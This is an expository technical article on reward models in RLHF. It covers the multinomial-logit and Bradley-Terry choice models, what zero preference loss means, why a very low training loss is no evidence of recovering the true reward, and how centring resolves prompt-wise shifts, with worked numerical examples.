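# When a Reward Model with Zero Preference Loss Recovers the True Reward

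## Rewards, slates and the multinomial-logit choice model

A reward model is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, for how good the response is. Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but most people can pick the one they like best from a few candidates. The trained model can then be used in place of those people to score millions of responses that no person will read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the process of learning a reward from human choices and then adjusting a language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

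All of this depends on inferring rewards from people's choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption, which developers now apply to language models, is decades older than those models.

### How people supply the data

Preference collection starts with a language model that already writes plausible responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) reviews a pipeline in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, gather preferences, fit a reward, and then apply reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns, for each prompt, a probability to every response. The fixed model that generates the responses is the reference policy, written $\pi_0$.

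For a prompt $x$, the reference policy independently generates $K \ge 2$ responses $a_1, \dots, a_K$, which form a slate. A person sees the whole slate and picks one response. Each record in the dataset consists of the prompt, the slate and the position $y$ of the chosen response.

Most datasets use pairs. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes the standard record as a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used slates of four, reasoning that a person who has already read the prompt can weigh more options with little extra effort. In early experiments they had asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. About 5,000 four-way choices were enough to teach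 a model a style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, and they used 60,000 for summarisation.

These choices are noisy. When the researchers did some of the four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The disagreement reflects both differences in taste and indecision between similar texts. Either way, a single choice is a poor guide to which response is best, but one can hope to model the probability of each choice.

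### The choice probability and the loss

Suppose that some true reward $R^\star(x,a)$ lies behind the choices. The multinomial-logit model, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, adopts for slates of any size, assigns to a reward $R$ the choice probabilities

$$P_R(y=k \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_K) = \frac{\exp(R(x,a_k))}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(R(x,a_l))}.$$

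The exponential turns each reward into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. A response with a higher reward is chosen more often, though never with certainty. We assume that people choose with these probabilities when $R = R^\star$. Calling $R^\star$ the "true" reward means only that it is the function that governs their choices. Ziegler and colleagues caution that a good fit to labelers' judgments does not show that those judgments capture what anyone really cares about.

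With $K=2$, dividing top and bottom by $\exp(R(x,a_1))$ gives

$$P_R(y=1 \mid x,a_1,a_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[R(x,a_1)-R(x,a_2)]\big)},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

To fit a reward, one looks for the function under which the observed choices were most probable. For a single record this means making the following loss small:

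$$\ell = \log \sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(R(x,a_l)) - R(x,a_y).$$

The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. Training searches a model class, the set of reward functions that the network can represent, for the function with the lowest average loss over the dataset. For pairs, the loss reduces to $\log(1+\exp(-[\text{chosen reward}-\text{rejected reward}]))$. This is why Zhao (2026) calls reward-model training logistic regression on reward differences in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

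Take a slate of three responses A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials sum to 11.107.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Choice probability | Loss when a person picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

A labeler who chooses with these probabilities picks something other than the best response a third of the time. Two such labelers, choosing independently, would agree only about 51% of the time, so low agreement between labelers is compatible with a single definite reward behind their choices.

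The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of response $k$ is $P_R(k) - 1$ if $k$ is chosen and $P_R(k)$ otherwise. In the example, if a person picks B, a gradient step raises B's reward in proportion to 0.755 and lowers those of A and C in proportion to 0.665 and 0.090. Over many choices from this slate, these changes cancel if and only if the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies with which people pick each response.

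### Why choices measure reward differences

Divide the probability of one response in a slate by that of another. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\frac{P_R(y=i)}{P_R(y=j)} = \frac{\exp(R(x,a_i))}{\exp(R(x,a_j))}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{P_R(y=i)}{P_R(y=j)} = R(x,a_i)-R(x,a_j).$$

The left-hand ratio is the odds of $a_i$ against $a_j$. Its logarithm equals the difference between their rewards and does not depend on the other $K-2$ responses. Kang's proof that a perfect fit recovers the reward relies on this ratio.

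In the example, the odds of A against B are 0.665 to 0.245, or 2.718 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.718 is 1, which is the difference between their rewards. Removing C raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.731 and 0.269, while adding a fourth response with reward 3 to the original three lowers them to 0.237 and 0.087. The odds of A against B remain 2.718 to 1 in both cases.

The exact choice probabilities for a slate therefore determine the differences between its rewards. The rewards 2, 1, 0 and 4, 2, 0 give the same ranking, but the second set gives different choice probabilities (0.867, 0.117 and 0.016), so a large enough sample of choices would distinguish the two. A person who always picks the response with the highest reward would pick A under both sets, and would still do so if A's reward were 100. Showing this person every pair would establish that A beats B and B beats C, but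 no amount of further data would reveal the size of the gaps.

People's inconsistency makes the size of their preferences measurable. The measurement depends on the assumption that this inconsistency follows the multinomial-logit formula, and people may well not choose that way. It also gives only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, because adding the same number to all of those rewards changes no choice probability.

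### From chess tournaments to language models

The pairwise formula goes back to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. It takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce supplied a reason for using it, and an extension to more than two options. His Choice Axiom requires that narrowing a set of options to a smaller set leave the relative chances of the remaining ones unchanged. If $p_T(i)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from the full set $T$, then the probability of choosing it from a subset $S$ must be $p_T(i)$ divided by the sum of $p_T(k)$ over all $k$ in $S$. Treat the numbers $p_T(i)$ as weights, call their logarithms rewards, and this is the multinomial-logit model; with two options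 in $S$ it is Bradley-Terry. The implication runs the other way too, so to assume the formula for every subset is to assume the axiom. Thompson and Singh arrived at the pairwise formula by another road in 1967: a person perceives the worth of each option with some random error and takes whichever seems best, and if the errors follow an extreme value distribution, Bradley-Terry comes out. Econometrics took up the many-option form through McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that reached print in 1974. Machine learning came to it much later. By 2017 Christiano and colleagues were training agents in simulated environments from human comparisons, and two years afterwards Ziegler and colleagues fitted the multinomial-logit model to choices among passages of text. Fitting Bradley-Terry is still the dominant approach to learning from comparisons,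 according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

### What happens to the fitted reward

The simpler use of a fitted reward is ranking. A system generates several responses to a prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, so the order of the others does not matter.

The other use changes the language model itself. Maximising the reward outright is risky, because a fitted reward is trustworthy only for responses like those people compared, and a policy that strays far from them may find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for departing from $\pi_0$. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. For each prompt the aim is to maximise

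$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(x,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where a larger $\eta$ makes departures cheaper. The solution has a closed form, the KL-tilted policy:

$$\pi_R(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\exp(\eta R(x,a))}{Z_R(x)},$$

with $Z_R(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this definition for the reward, which gives $R(x,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_R(x)$, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and what remains is $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_R(x) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_R)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_R$.

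Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With $\eta = 1$, the tilt changes these to about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. A has the highest reward, but B is now the most probable response because the reference policy gave it three times the probability of A. As $\eta$ grows, the tilted policy concentrates on A, and as $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, it returns to the reference policy. Large language models have too many possible responses for developers to enumerate, so they approximate the tilt, often with reinforcement learning.

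*Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same algebra to fit the tilted policy directly to the comparisons, leaving the reward implicit. This works because the reward equals a log ratio of policies plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Kang shows that for pairs, with matching model classes, this method's loss equals the reward model's loss on every dataset, so questions about what a perfect fit establishes apply here too.

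Tilting reweights responses, but a response with probability zero stays at zero. If the reward stays between $-B$ and $B$, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\eta B}$, which is about 7.4 when $B$ and $\eta$ are both 1. Only responses in the support of the reference policy matter. For discrete responses such as strings of text, the support is the set of responses with positive probability. In general, it is the set of responses whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. For a language model, this set is larger in theory than in practice. Zhao notes that such models usually give every next token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

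### When the fit is perfect

A statement holds for almost every prompt if the set of prompts for which it fails has probability zero. When there are finitely many prompts, each with positive probability, this means the statement holds for all of them. With a continuum of possible prompts, it can fail for some, but the probability of sampling one of them is zero.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that someone with unlimited data could work it out. Under the multinomial-logit model, reward differences within a slate are identified by the log-odds formula, but they are not identified if the person choosing never errs.

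A model class is realisable if it contains the true reward. If it does not, the learner may get only the closest available approximation, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For pairwise comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues show that if the class is realisable, any reward with the lowest possible expected loss reproduces the true choice probabilities for almost every pair that the data compare. This does not guarantee recovery of the true reward, since different rewards can give the same probabilities.

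A reward that fits people's choices perfectly agrees with the true reward on every response in the reference policy's support, for almost every prompt, if two conditions hold. First, people choose by the multinomial-logit model from slates that the reference policy generates independently. Second, both rewards are bounded, vary continuously with the response, and average zero under the reference policy for each prompt.

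## What "zero preference loss" means

"Zero preference loss" could mean that a reward model's average loss is exactly zero, that its expected loss equals the true reward's, or that its loss on a finite dataset is as low as training can make it. The recovery theorem assumes the second meaning. No finite reward has a loss of exactly zero, and the reward with the lowest training loss can be very far from the true one.

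### A loss of exactly zero

The loss on a record is zero only if the model gave the chosen response a probability of one. Rewriting the loss in terms of reward differences shows why this never happens:

$$\ell = \log\Big(1+\sum_{l\neq y}\exp\big(R(x,a_l)-R(x,a_y)\big)\Big).$$

Every exponential is positive, so the loss is positive for any finite rewards. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-2B})$, which is 0.127 when $K=2$ and $B=1$. Kang gives an upper bound on the loss of $\log K + 2B$.

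The average loss could approach zero only if, in every record, the gap between the chosen response's reward and the others' rewards grew without limit. People who follow the multinomial-logit model sometimes pick the worse response, and under such a reward the loss on each of those choices would also grow without limit. Even the true reward has a positive expected loss, because people's choices are random.

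Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 1. The better response then wins with probability 0.731. The true reward has a loss of 0.313 when the better response wins and 1.313 when it loses, so its average loss is $0.731\times0.313+0.269\times1.313=0.582$ nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). No reward can have a lower average loss on this pair.

### Zero excess loss

Excess loss is a reward's expected loss minus the true reward's expected loss. The expectation is over the whole population of prompts, slates from the reference policy, and choices that follow the true reward.

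To calculate it, fix a prompt and a slate. Let $p^\star_k$ be the true probability that a person chooses response $k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability under a candidate reward $R$. The candidate's loss is $-\log p_k$ when the person chooses $k$, so its expected loss on this slate is $-\sum_k p^\star_k\log p_k$. The true reward's is $-\sum_k p^\star_k\log p^\star_k$, the entropy of the choice. Subtracting gives

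$$\sum_{k=1}^K p^\star_k\log\frac{p^\star_k}{p_k}=\mathrm{KL}(p^\star\,\|\,p).$$

This is the same KL divergence that served to penalise policies, now applied to choice probabilities. Averaging over prompts and slates gives the excess loss of $R$:

$$\mathcal L(R)-\mathcal L(R^\star)=\mathbb E_{x,a_1,\dots,a_K}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{R^\star}(\cdot\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_K)\,\big\|\,P_R(\cdot\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_K)\big)\Big].$$

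Kang uses an elementary inequality to show when this is zero. For any positive $z$, $-\log z\ge 1-z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Setting $z=p_k/p^\star_k$ in each term gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^\star\,\|\,p)\ \ge\ \sum_k p^\star_k\Big(1-\frac{p_k}{p^\star_k}\Big)=\sum_k p^\star_k-\sum_k p_k=0.$$

Since every $p^\star_k$ is positive, equality holds only if $p_k=p^\star_k$ for every response. The excess loss is an average of nonnegative terms over slates, so it is zero only if almost all of those terms are zero. A reward therefore has zero excess loss if and only if it gives the true choice probabilities on almost every slate. The theorem uses this agreement to draw conclusions about the rewards.

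Suppose the fitted gap is 2 for the pair with a true gap of 1. The ranking is right, but the model gives the better response a probability of 0.881. Its loss is 0.127 when that response wins and 2.127 when it loses, for an expected loss of 0.665 and an excess of 0.083. A model that gave the two responses equal rewards would have an expected loss of 0.693 and an excess of 0.111, so doubling the gap adds about three quarters as much loss as setting it to zero.

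The loss alone does not show how large the excess is, because the floor depends on how close the two responses are in true reward. The floor is 0.693 for pairs with a true gap of 0, 0.582 for a gap of 1 and 0.191 for a gap of 3. An expected loss of 0.582 would therefore be at the floor for a dataset where every gap is 1, but well above it where every gap is 3. When the reference policy generates the same response twice, the pair has a loss of 0.693 under every reward. Such pairs only add a constant to the loss, as Pukdee and colleagues make explicit in their derivation.

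### Minimising the loss on a finite dataset

Developers cannot compute the expected loss, so they minimise the average loss over the records they have. This can give a very different result when a pair has only one record.

Suppose that a person has compared two responses once and picked the better one. The training loss on this record is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the fitted gap, and it keeps falling as $d$ grows. With a true gap of 1, the expected loss on new choices behaves differently:

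| Fitted gap | Predicted probability that the better response wins | Loss on the single record | Expected loss on new choices | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.665 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.351 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.689 | 2.107 |

No finite gap minimises the training loss. If the person had picked the worse response, which happens 27% of the time, the fitted gap would grow without bound in the wrong direction.

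*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of this problem. Three responses have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second a thousand times, which is enough to estimate the difference in their rewards accurately, but compares the first with the third only once. The third response has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it does, the fitted reward scores it infinitely higher than the first, which is actually the best response.

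They also prove that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the excess loss of the full fit exceeds any chosen bound with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, each of the $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of involving the rare pair. That pair appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and the wrong response wins in 27% of those, or about 10% of all datasets.

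The same paper shows that if the responses and the frequencies of the comparisons stay fixed while the number of records grows, the fitted reward converges to the true one (up to a constant), because even a rare pair eventually accumulates many records. Chatbot rankings come close to this situation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, by contrast, a given response is typically compared with another only once.

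Larger preference datasets usually contain more prompts, and each new prompt brings new responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) grows a dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 disjoint pairs of responses. If every response had its own freely adjustable reward, fitting these data would push the reward gap within every pair to infinity at any dataset size.

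### Ford's condition for a finite fit

In 1957 Ford worked out when a best fit with finite rewards exists, for the case where each response has its own reward. Hunter (2004) uses his condition in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. The condition is that for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten one in the other at least once. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, the arrows must lead from any response to any other. For reward models, this must hold separately for each prompt.

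To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group wins every comparison against the other. Adding 1 to all the rewards in the winning group leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and makes every observed result between the groups more probable. Each time we do this, the training loss falls, so it has no minimum. If no comparisons link the groups, the gap between their rewards can take any value without affecting the loss.

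The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds for $m$ responses whose highest and lowest rewards differ by $D$. When the rewards are sorted, at least one pair of neighbours must differ by $D/(m-1)$ or more. The condition guarantees that some response below that gap beat one above it in the data, and the loss on this record is more than $D/(m-1)$. If $D$ is large enough, the training loss is therefore worse than if all the rewards were equal, so the best fit has a finite $D$. Hunter shows that this fit is also unique, apart from a constant added to every reward.

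The argument also works for larger slates if a chosen response counts as beating every other response in its slate. Hunter proves the corresponding result for full rankings and gives an example from the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so their fitted ratings would have been minus infinity. He removed them before fitting the other 83.

If a person's choices all fit a single ranking, they violate Ford's condition, because nothing beats the top response. With three responses, the condition requires at least a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The fitted gaps are finite only if the dataset contains this kind of inconsistency.

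Repeated comparisons help, but slowly when the gap is large. If two responses have a true reward gap of 1, the same one wins ten comparisons in a row 4% of the time. With a gap of 3, this happens 62% of the time.

### Why a very low training loss is no evidence of recovery

A neural network computes all rewards from the same weights, so a comparison between two responses also affects the rewards of others. This can keep the fitted reward gaps finite, but only if the network cannot fit every choice in the dataset. Data are separable if some reward in the model class puts the chosen response strictly above every alternative in every record. Multiplying that reward by ever larger numbers then drives the training loss towards zero. If the class limits the size of rewards, they grow until they reach the limit.

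When no two pairs share an item and each pair has one recorded choice, a sufficiently flexible network can fit any set of labels. Its training loss could get close to zero even if coin tosses had decided every choice. A loss that low shows that the model is flexible and was trained for long enough, but it would have been just as low if the true reward were different or didn't exist.

Suppose there are 100,000 disjoint pairs of responses, each with a true reward gap of 1 and one recorded choice. People pick the worse response in about 27% of them. A network that memorises the choices, scoring each chosen response 10 above the rejected one, has a training loss of 0.00005, while the true reward has a training loss of about 0.58. On new choices between the same responses, the true reward's expected loss is still 0.58, but the network's is 3.93. Anyone selecting by training loss would therefore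 choose the network, which is the worse model. A training loss well below the 0.58 floor is a sign that a model has fitted noise.

Practitioners have seen this kind of overfitting for years. Ouyang and colleagues observed in 2022 that the loss on held-out data can get worse after one epoch (one pass through the training data), and Zhu and colleagues start from that observation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports trying longer schedules for a reward model with 72 billion parameters and getting the best results from a single epoch. These findings fit the explanation above, but they do not show how much of the deterioration comes from runaway gaps.

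*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related pattern. With prolonged training, reward scores rose and the training loss fell, but the model became no better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Both scores mostly drifted upward together, so the gap between them stayed much the same instead of growing without limit. Raising both scores equally does not change the loss.

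Even a small excess loss can leave the ranking wrong. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider model classes in which every reward gives nearly the same score to both responses in some particular pair. If people always prefer one of them and no reward in the class can make the gap larger than 0.01, the lowest achievable loss is 0.688. A reward that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as good, but it does not rank the preferred response higher. They prove that for such classes a near-minimal loss gives no general guarantee about ranking errors. However, their example requires a person who never errs. Under the multinomial-logit model, with the true reward in the class, people would choose almost at random between these two responses, and picking the worse one would lower the reward by at most 0.01.

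### What early stopping and regularisation decide

Since the training loss has no finite minimum on separable data, the size of the fitted gaps must depend on something else, which may be the length of training. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the gap of a single pair with one record, starting from zero and moving in small steps. Once the step sizes add up to $t$, the gap satisfies $d+e^d=1+t$. It is about 2.2 when $t=10$, 4.6 when $t=100$ and 6.9 when $t=1000$. Stopping early gives a plausible gap, but its size depends on the training schedule and would be the same whether the true gap was 0.1 or 5.

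Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large rewards or overconfident predictions, has a similar effect. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$, the fitted gap for the same record is 1.6 if $\lambda=0.1$, 3.4 if $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 if $\lambda=0.001$. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty whose pull grows without limit as a predicted choice probability approaches one, so the loss on each record has a unique minimum at a finite gap. The record itself does not determine how strong the penalty should be.

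Zhu and colleagues address this by changing the labels during training. After each epoch, they move the recorded choices towards the model's own predictions, so a label of 1 might become 0.9. With a label of 0.9, the loss is smallest at a finite reward gap, $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$. Pairs with many comparisons still converge to their true gaps, while pairs with few have little influence on training, so their gaps stay near their initial values.

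Early stopping and regularisation can still help. A moderate gap leads to far less loss on new choices than an infinite one, and developers can tune the settings on held-out data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) attributes severe failures of the ordinary model to overfitting when comparisons are scarce. Its alternative can overfit too, so its experiments use cross-validation to choose the number of updates, repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data to see which number works best.

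When a pair has only one recorded comparison, useful information about the size of the gap must come from other comparisons, through the network's ability to generalise, or from another kind of data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as how quickly people answer, assuming that quick answers indicate strong preferences. In simulations where this was true, the method needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well.

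Held-out loss is a much better guide than training loss because it estimates the expected loss. However, the excess cannot be calculated from it without knowing the floor. Asking several people to choose from the same slate helps to estimate the floor. Two independent choices between the same pair agree 61% of the time when the true gap is 1, and 91% of the time when it is 3.

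## Rewards that choices cannot tell apart, and what centring does

A reward with zero excess loss can still differ from the true reward on every response. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, a model that scores them 102, 101 and 100 predicts the same choices. On another prompt, its scores could all be 50 too low. These shifts don't change the loss on any dataset, so collecting more choices would not reveal them.

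### The prompt-wise shift

A prompt-wise shift adds to the reward a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

$$R'(x,a)=R(x,a)+c(x).$$

This multiplies every exponential in the choice formula by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels:

$$P_{R'}(y=k\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_K)=\frac{e^{c(x)}\exp(R(x,a_k))}{e^{c(x)}\sum_{l}\exp(R(x,a_l))}=P_R(y=k\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_K).$$

The KL-tilted policy does not change either. Its normalising number becomes $Z_{R'}(x)=e^{\eta c(x)}Z_R(x)$, so

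$$\pi_{R'}(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta c(x)}\exp(\eta R(x,a))}{e^{\eta c(x)}Z_R(x)}=\pi_R(a\mid x).$$

The top-ranked response stays the same because $R'(x,a)\ge R'(x,b)$ exactly when $R(x,a)\ge R(x,b)$. Ties also stay the same, so any tie-breaking rule that depends only on the tied responses gives the same result.

Within a single slate, choices determine the rewards up to a constant shift, because the log-odds fix every difference between rewards. The tilted policy is just as informative. Kang shows that if two rewards produce the same tilted policy, then $R-R'=(\log Z_R-\log Z_{R'})/\eta$ on the support, and the right-hand side does not depend on the response. The top-ranked response alone gives much less information, since the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 1 have the same top response but do not differ by a constant.

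Training does not determine the overall level of the rewards. The derivative of the loss with respect to each reward in a slate is the response's predicted probability, minus one if that response was chosen. The probabilities sum to one, so the derivatives sum to zero. If every response had its own adjustable reward, gradient descent would therefore leave each slate's total reward unchanged. In a network with shared weights, the level can drift during training, and the preference loss does not correct this.

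### Centring under the reference policy

To centre a reward, take its average under the reference policy for each prompt and subtract it:

$$m_R(x)=\sum_{b}\pi_0(b\mid x)\,R(x,b),\qquad \bar R(x,a)=R(x,a)-m_R(x).$$

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of $0.5\times2+0.3\times1+0.2\times0=1.3$, so the centred rewards are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. The choice probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 have a mean of 101.3, so their centred rewards are the same.

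Each class of rewards that differ only by prompt-wise shifts contains exactly one centred member. If $R'=R+c(x)$ and both rewards have mean zero under $\pi_0$, then averaging both sides under $\pi_0$ gives $c(x)=0$. Two rewards that are equal up to a shift therefore become equal once we centre them both.

Centring adds no information about what people want. The recovery theorem compares the centred fitted reward with the centred true reward, and centring removes the true reward's overall level for each prompt. The centred rewards for two prompts can therefore be identical even if every response to one is excellent and every response to the other is useless.

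Centring can also double the bound on a reward. If the original reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the centred reward lies between $-2B$ and $2B$, and it can come close to $2B$ when a rare response has reward $B$ and the common ones have reward $-B$. A reward that is continuous in the response stays continuous, because centring subtracts the same number from every response to a prompt. For a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, centring the reward is the same as centring each feature. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, then becomes zero, but choices could never have revealed its weight.

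### Other ways to pick one reward from each class

Alternatives are to fix the reward of a particular response at zero or to make the rewards for each prompt sum to zero. Both are special cases of a rule that requires the average reward under a chosen reference policy to equal a known number in each situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this rule to infer rewards from observed behaviour. Putting all the policy's probability on one response fixes that response's reward, and spreading it evenly fixes the plain average. The known number need not be zero. If separate data contain actual rewards for responses from the reference policy, the number can be their average. The level of the rewards then carries real information, which comes from the extra data and not from the choices.

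A fixed response is convenient when the options include a natural baseline, such as doing nothing. A baseline that suits every prompt is harder to find for language models. The baseline must also appear in comparisons, and any error in its fitted reward shifts all the other rewards.

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses a different rule, which is built into its formula for the implicit reward. For a policy $\pi$, this reward is $\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$. When $\pi$ is the tilt of a reward $R$, it equals

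$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=R(x,a)-\frac1\eta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid x)\exp(\eta R(x,a')).$$

The subtracted term is the log-partition term, $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_R(x)$. After the subtraction, $\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\exp(\eta\,\cdot\text{reward})$ equals one, which is the requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to one. Adding $c$ to the reward would multiply this sum by $e^{\eta c}$, so only one member of each class satisfies the condition. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, every class has such a member. The method therefore gives up only the reward's level, which the choices did not determine.

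With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these rules turn the rewards 2, 1 and 0 into the following:

| Rule | Subtracted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre under the reference policy | 1.300 | 0.700 | −0.300 | −1.300 |
| Make the plain average zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| Fix A at zero | 2.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −2.000 |
| Log-partition, $\eta=1$ | 1.550 | 0.450 | −0.550 | −1.550 |
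| Log-partition, $\eta=5$ | 1.862 | 0.138 | −0.862 | −1.862 |

The gaps are the same in every row. The log-partition term approaches the mean reward as $\eta$ shrinks towards zero and the highest reward in the support as $\eta$ grows, so the implicit reward is not centred. Its average under the reference policy is $-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_R)$, which is zero only if $\pi_R=\pi_0$. In the example with $\eta=1$, the average is −0.25, so the implicit reward is 0.25 lower than a centred reward model on every response, even though the two predict the same choice probabilities.

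### Centring under different distributions

The same problem arises if two people centre the same reward under different policies. Under a policy that gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean reward is 0.5 and the centred rewards are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Each is 0.8 higher than the 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3 found above. The underlying rewards are identical, but the average squared difference between the two sets is 0.64, which could be mistaken for a substantial error.

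This can easily happen in practice when a developer centres one model on responses from an old policy and another on responses from its successor, or uses a dataset that mixes the outputs of several models. Centring both rewards again under one common distribution solves the problem, as does comparing the reward gaps between responses. If the difference between two rewards is the same for all responses to a prompt, they imply the same preferences among those responses.

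A language model has too many possible responses to sum over all their rewards, so the mean has to be estimated from a sample. In the running example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.78 under the reference policy, so the average of 16 sampled responses would typically be off by about 0.2. Using the same estimated mean for every response to the prompt turns this error into another prompt-wise shift. The shift doesn't affect comparisons within the prompt, but it makes two separately centred rewards look slightly different.

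### What one can do with the scores

The shift does not affect uses that depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, such as ranking responses, returning the best of several samples, and tilting the reference policy. We can also compare the average rewards of two policies across many prompts, provided both policies answer the same prompts, because the shift adds the same amount to both averages and cancels when we subtract them. Van der Laan and colleagues prove a more general version for decisions that unfold over time, where the cancellation requires both policies to face the same environment and the same discounting of later rewards.

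A single threshold for all prompts is unsafe. If a developer keeps every response that scores above 1.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 mean that only A is kept. If the scores for this prompt are all 5 higher, the developer keeps all three responses, and if they are 5 lower, none. The preference loss is the same in all three cases. Zhao therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* likewise states that a higher score means higher quality only among responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA trained this model with both Bradley-Terry and regression, so the warning is not limited to models fitted to choices alone.

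Centring makes the threshold well defined, but passing it doesn't show that a response is good. A centred score above zero means only that the response is better than the reference policy's average response to that prompt. Suppose all the responses to a difficult question are wrong and all the responses to an easy one are right. The best wrong answer may score 0.7 and the worst right answer −1.3, so a threshold of zero would keep the wrong answer and discard the right one. Centred scores are still useful for finding the prompts on which a response most exceeds the reference policy's average, as long as people are equally consistent in their choices across prompts.

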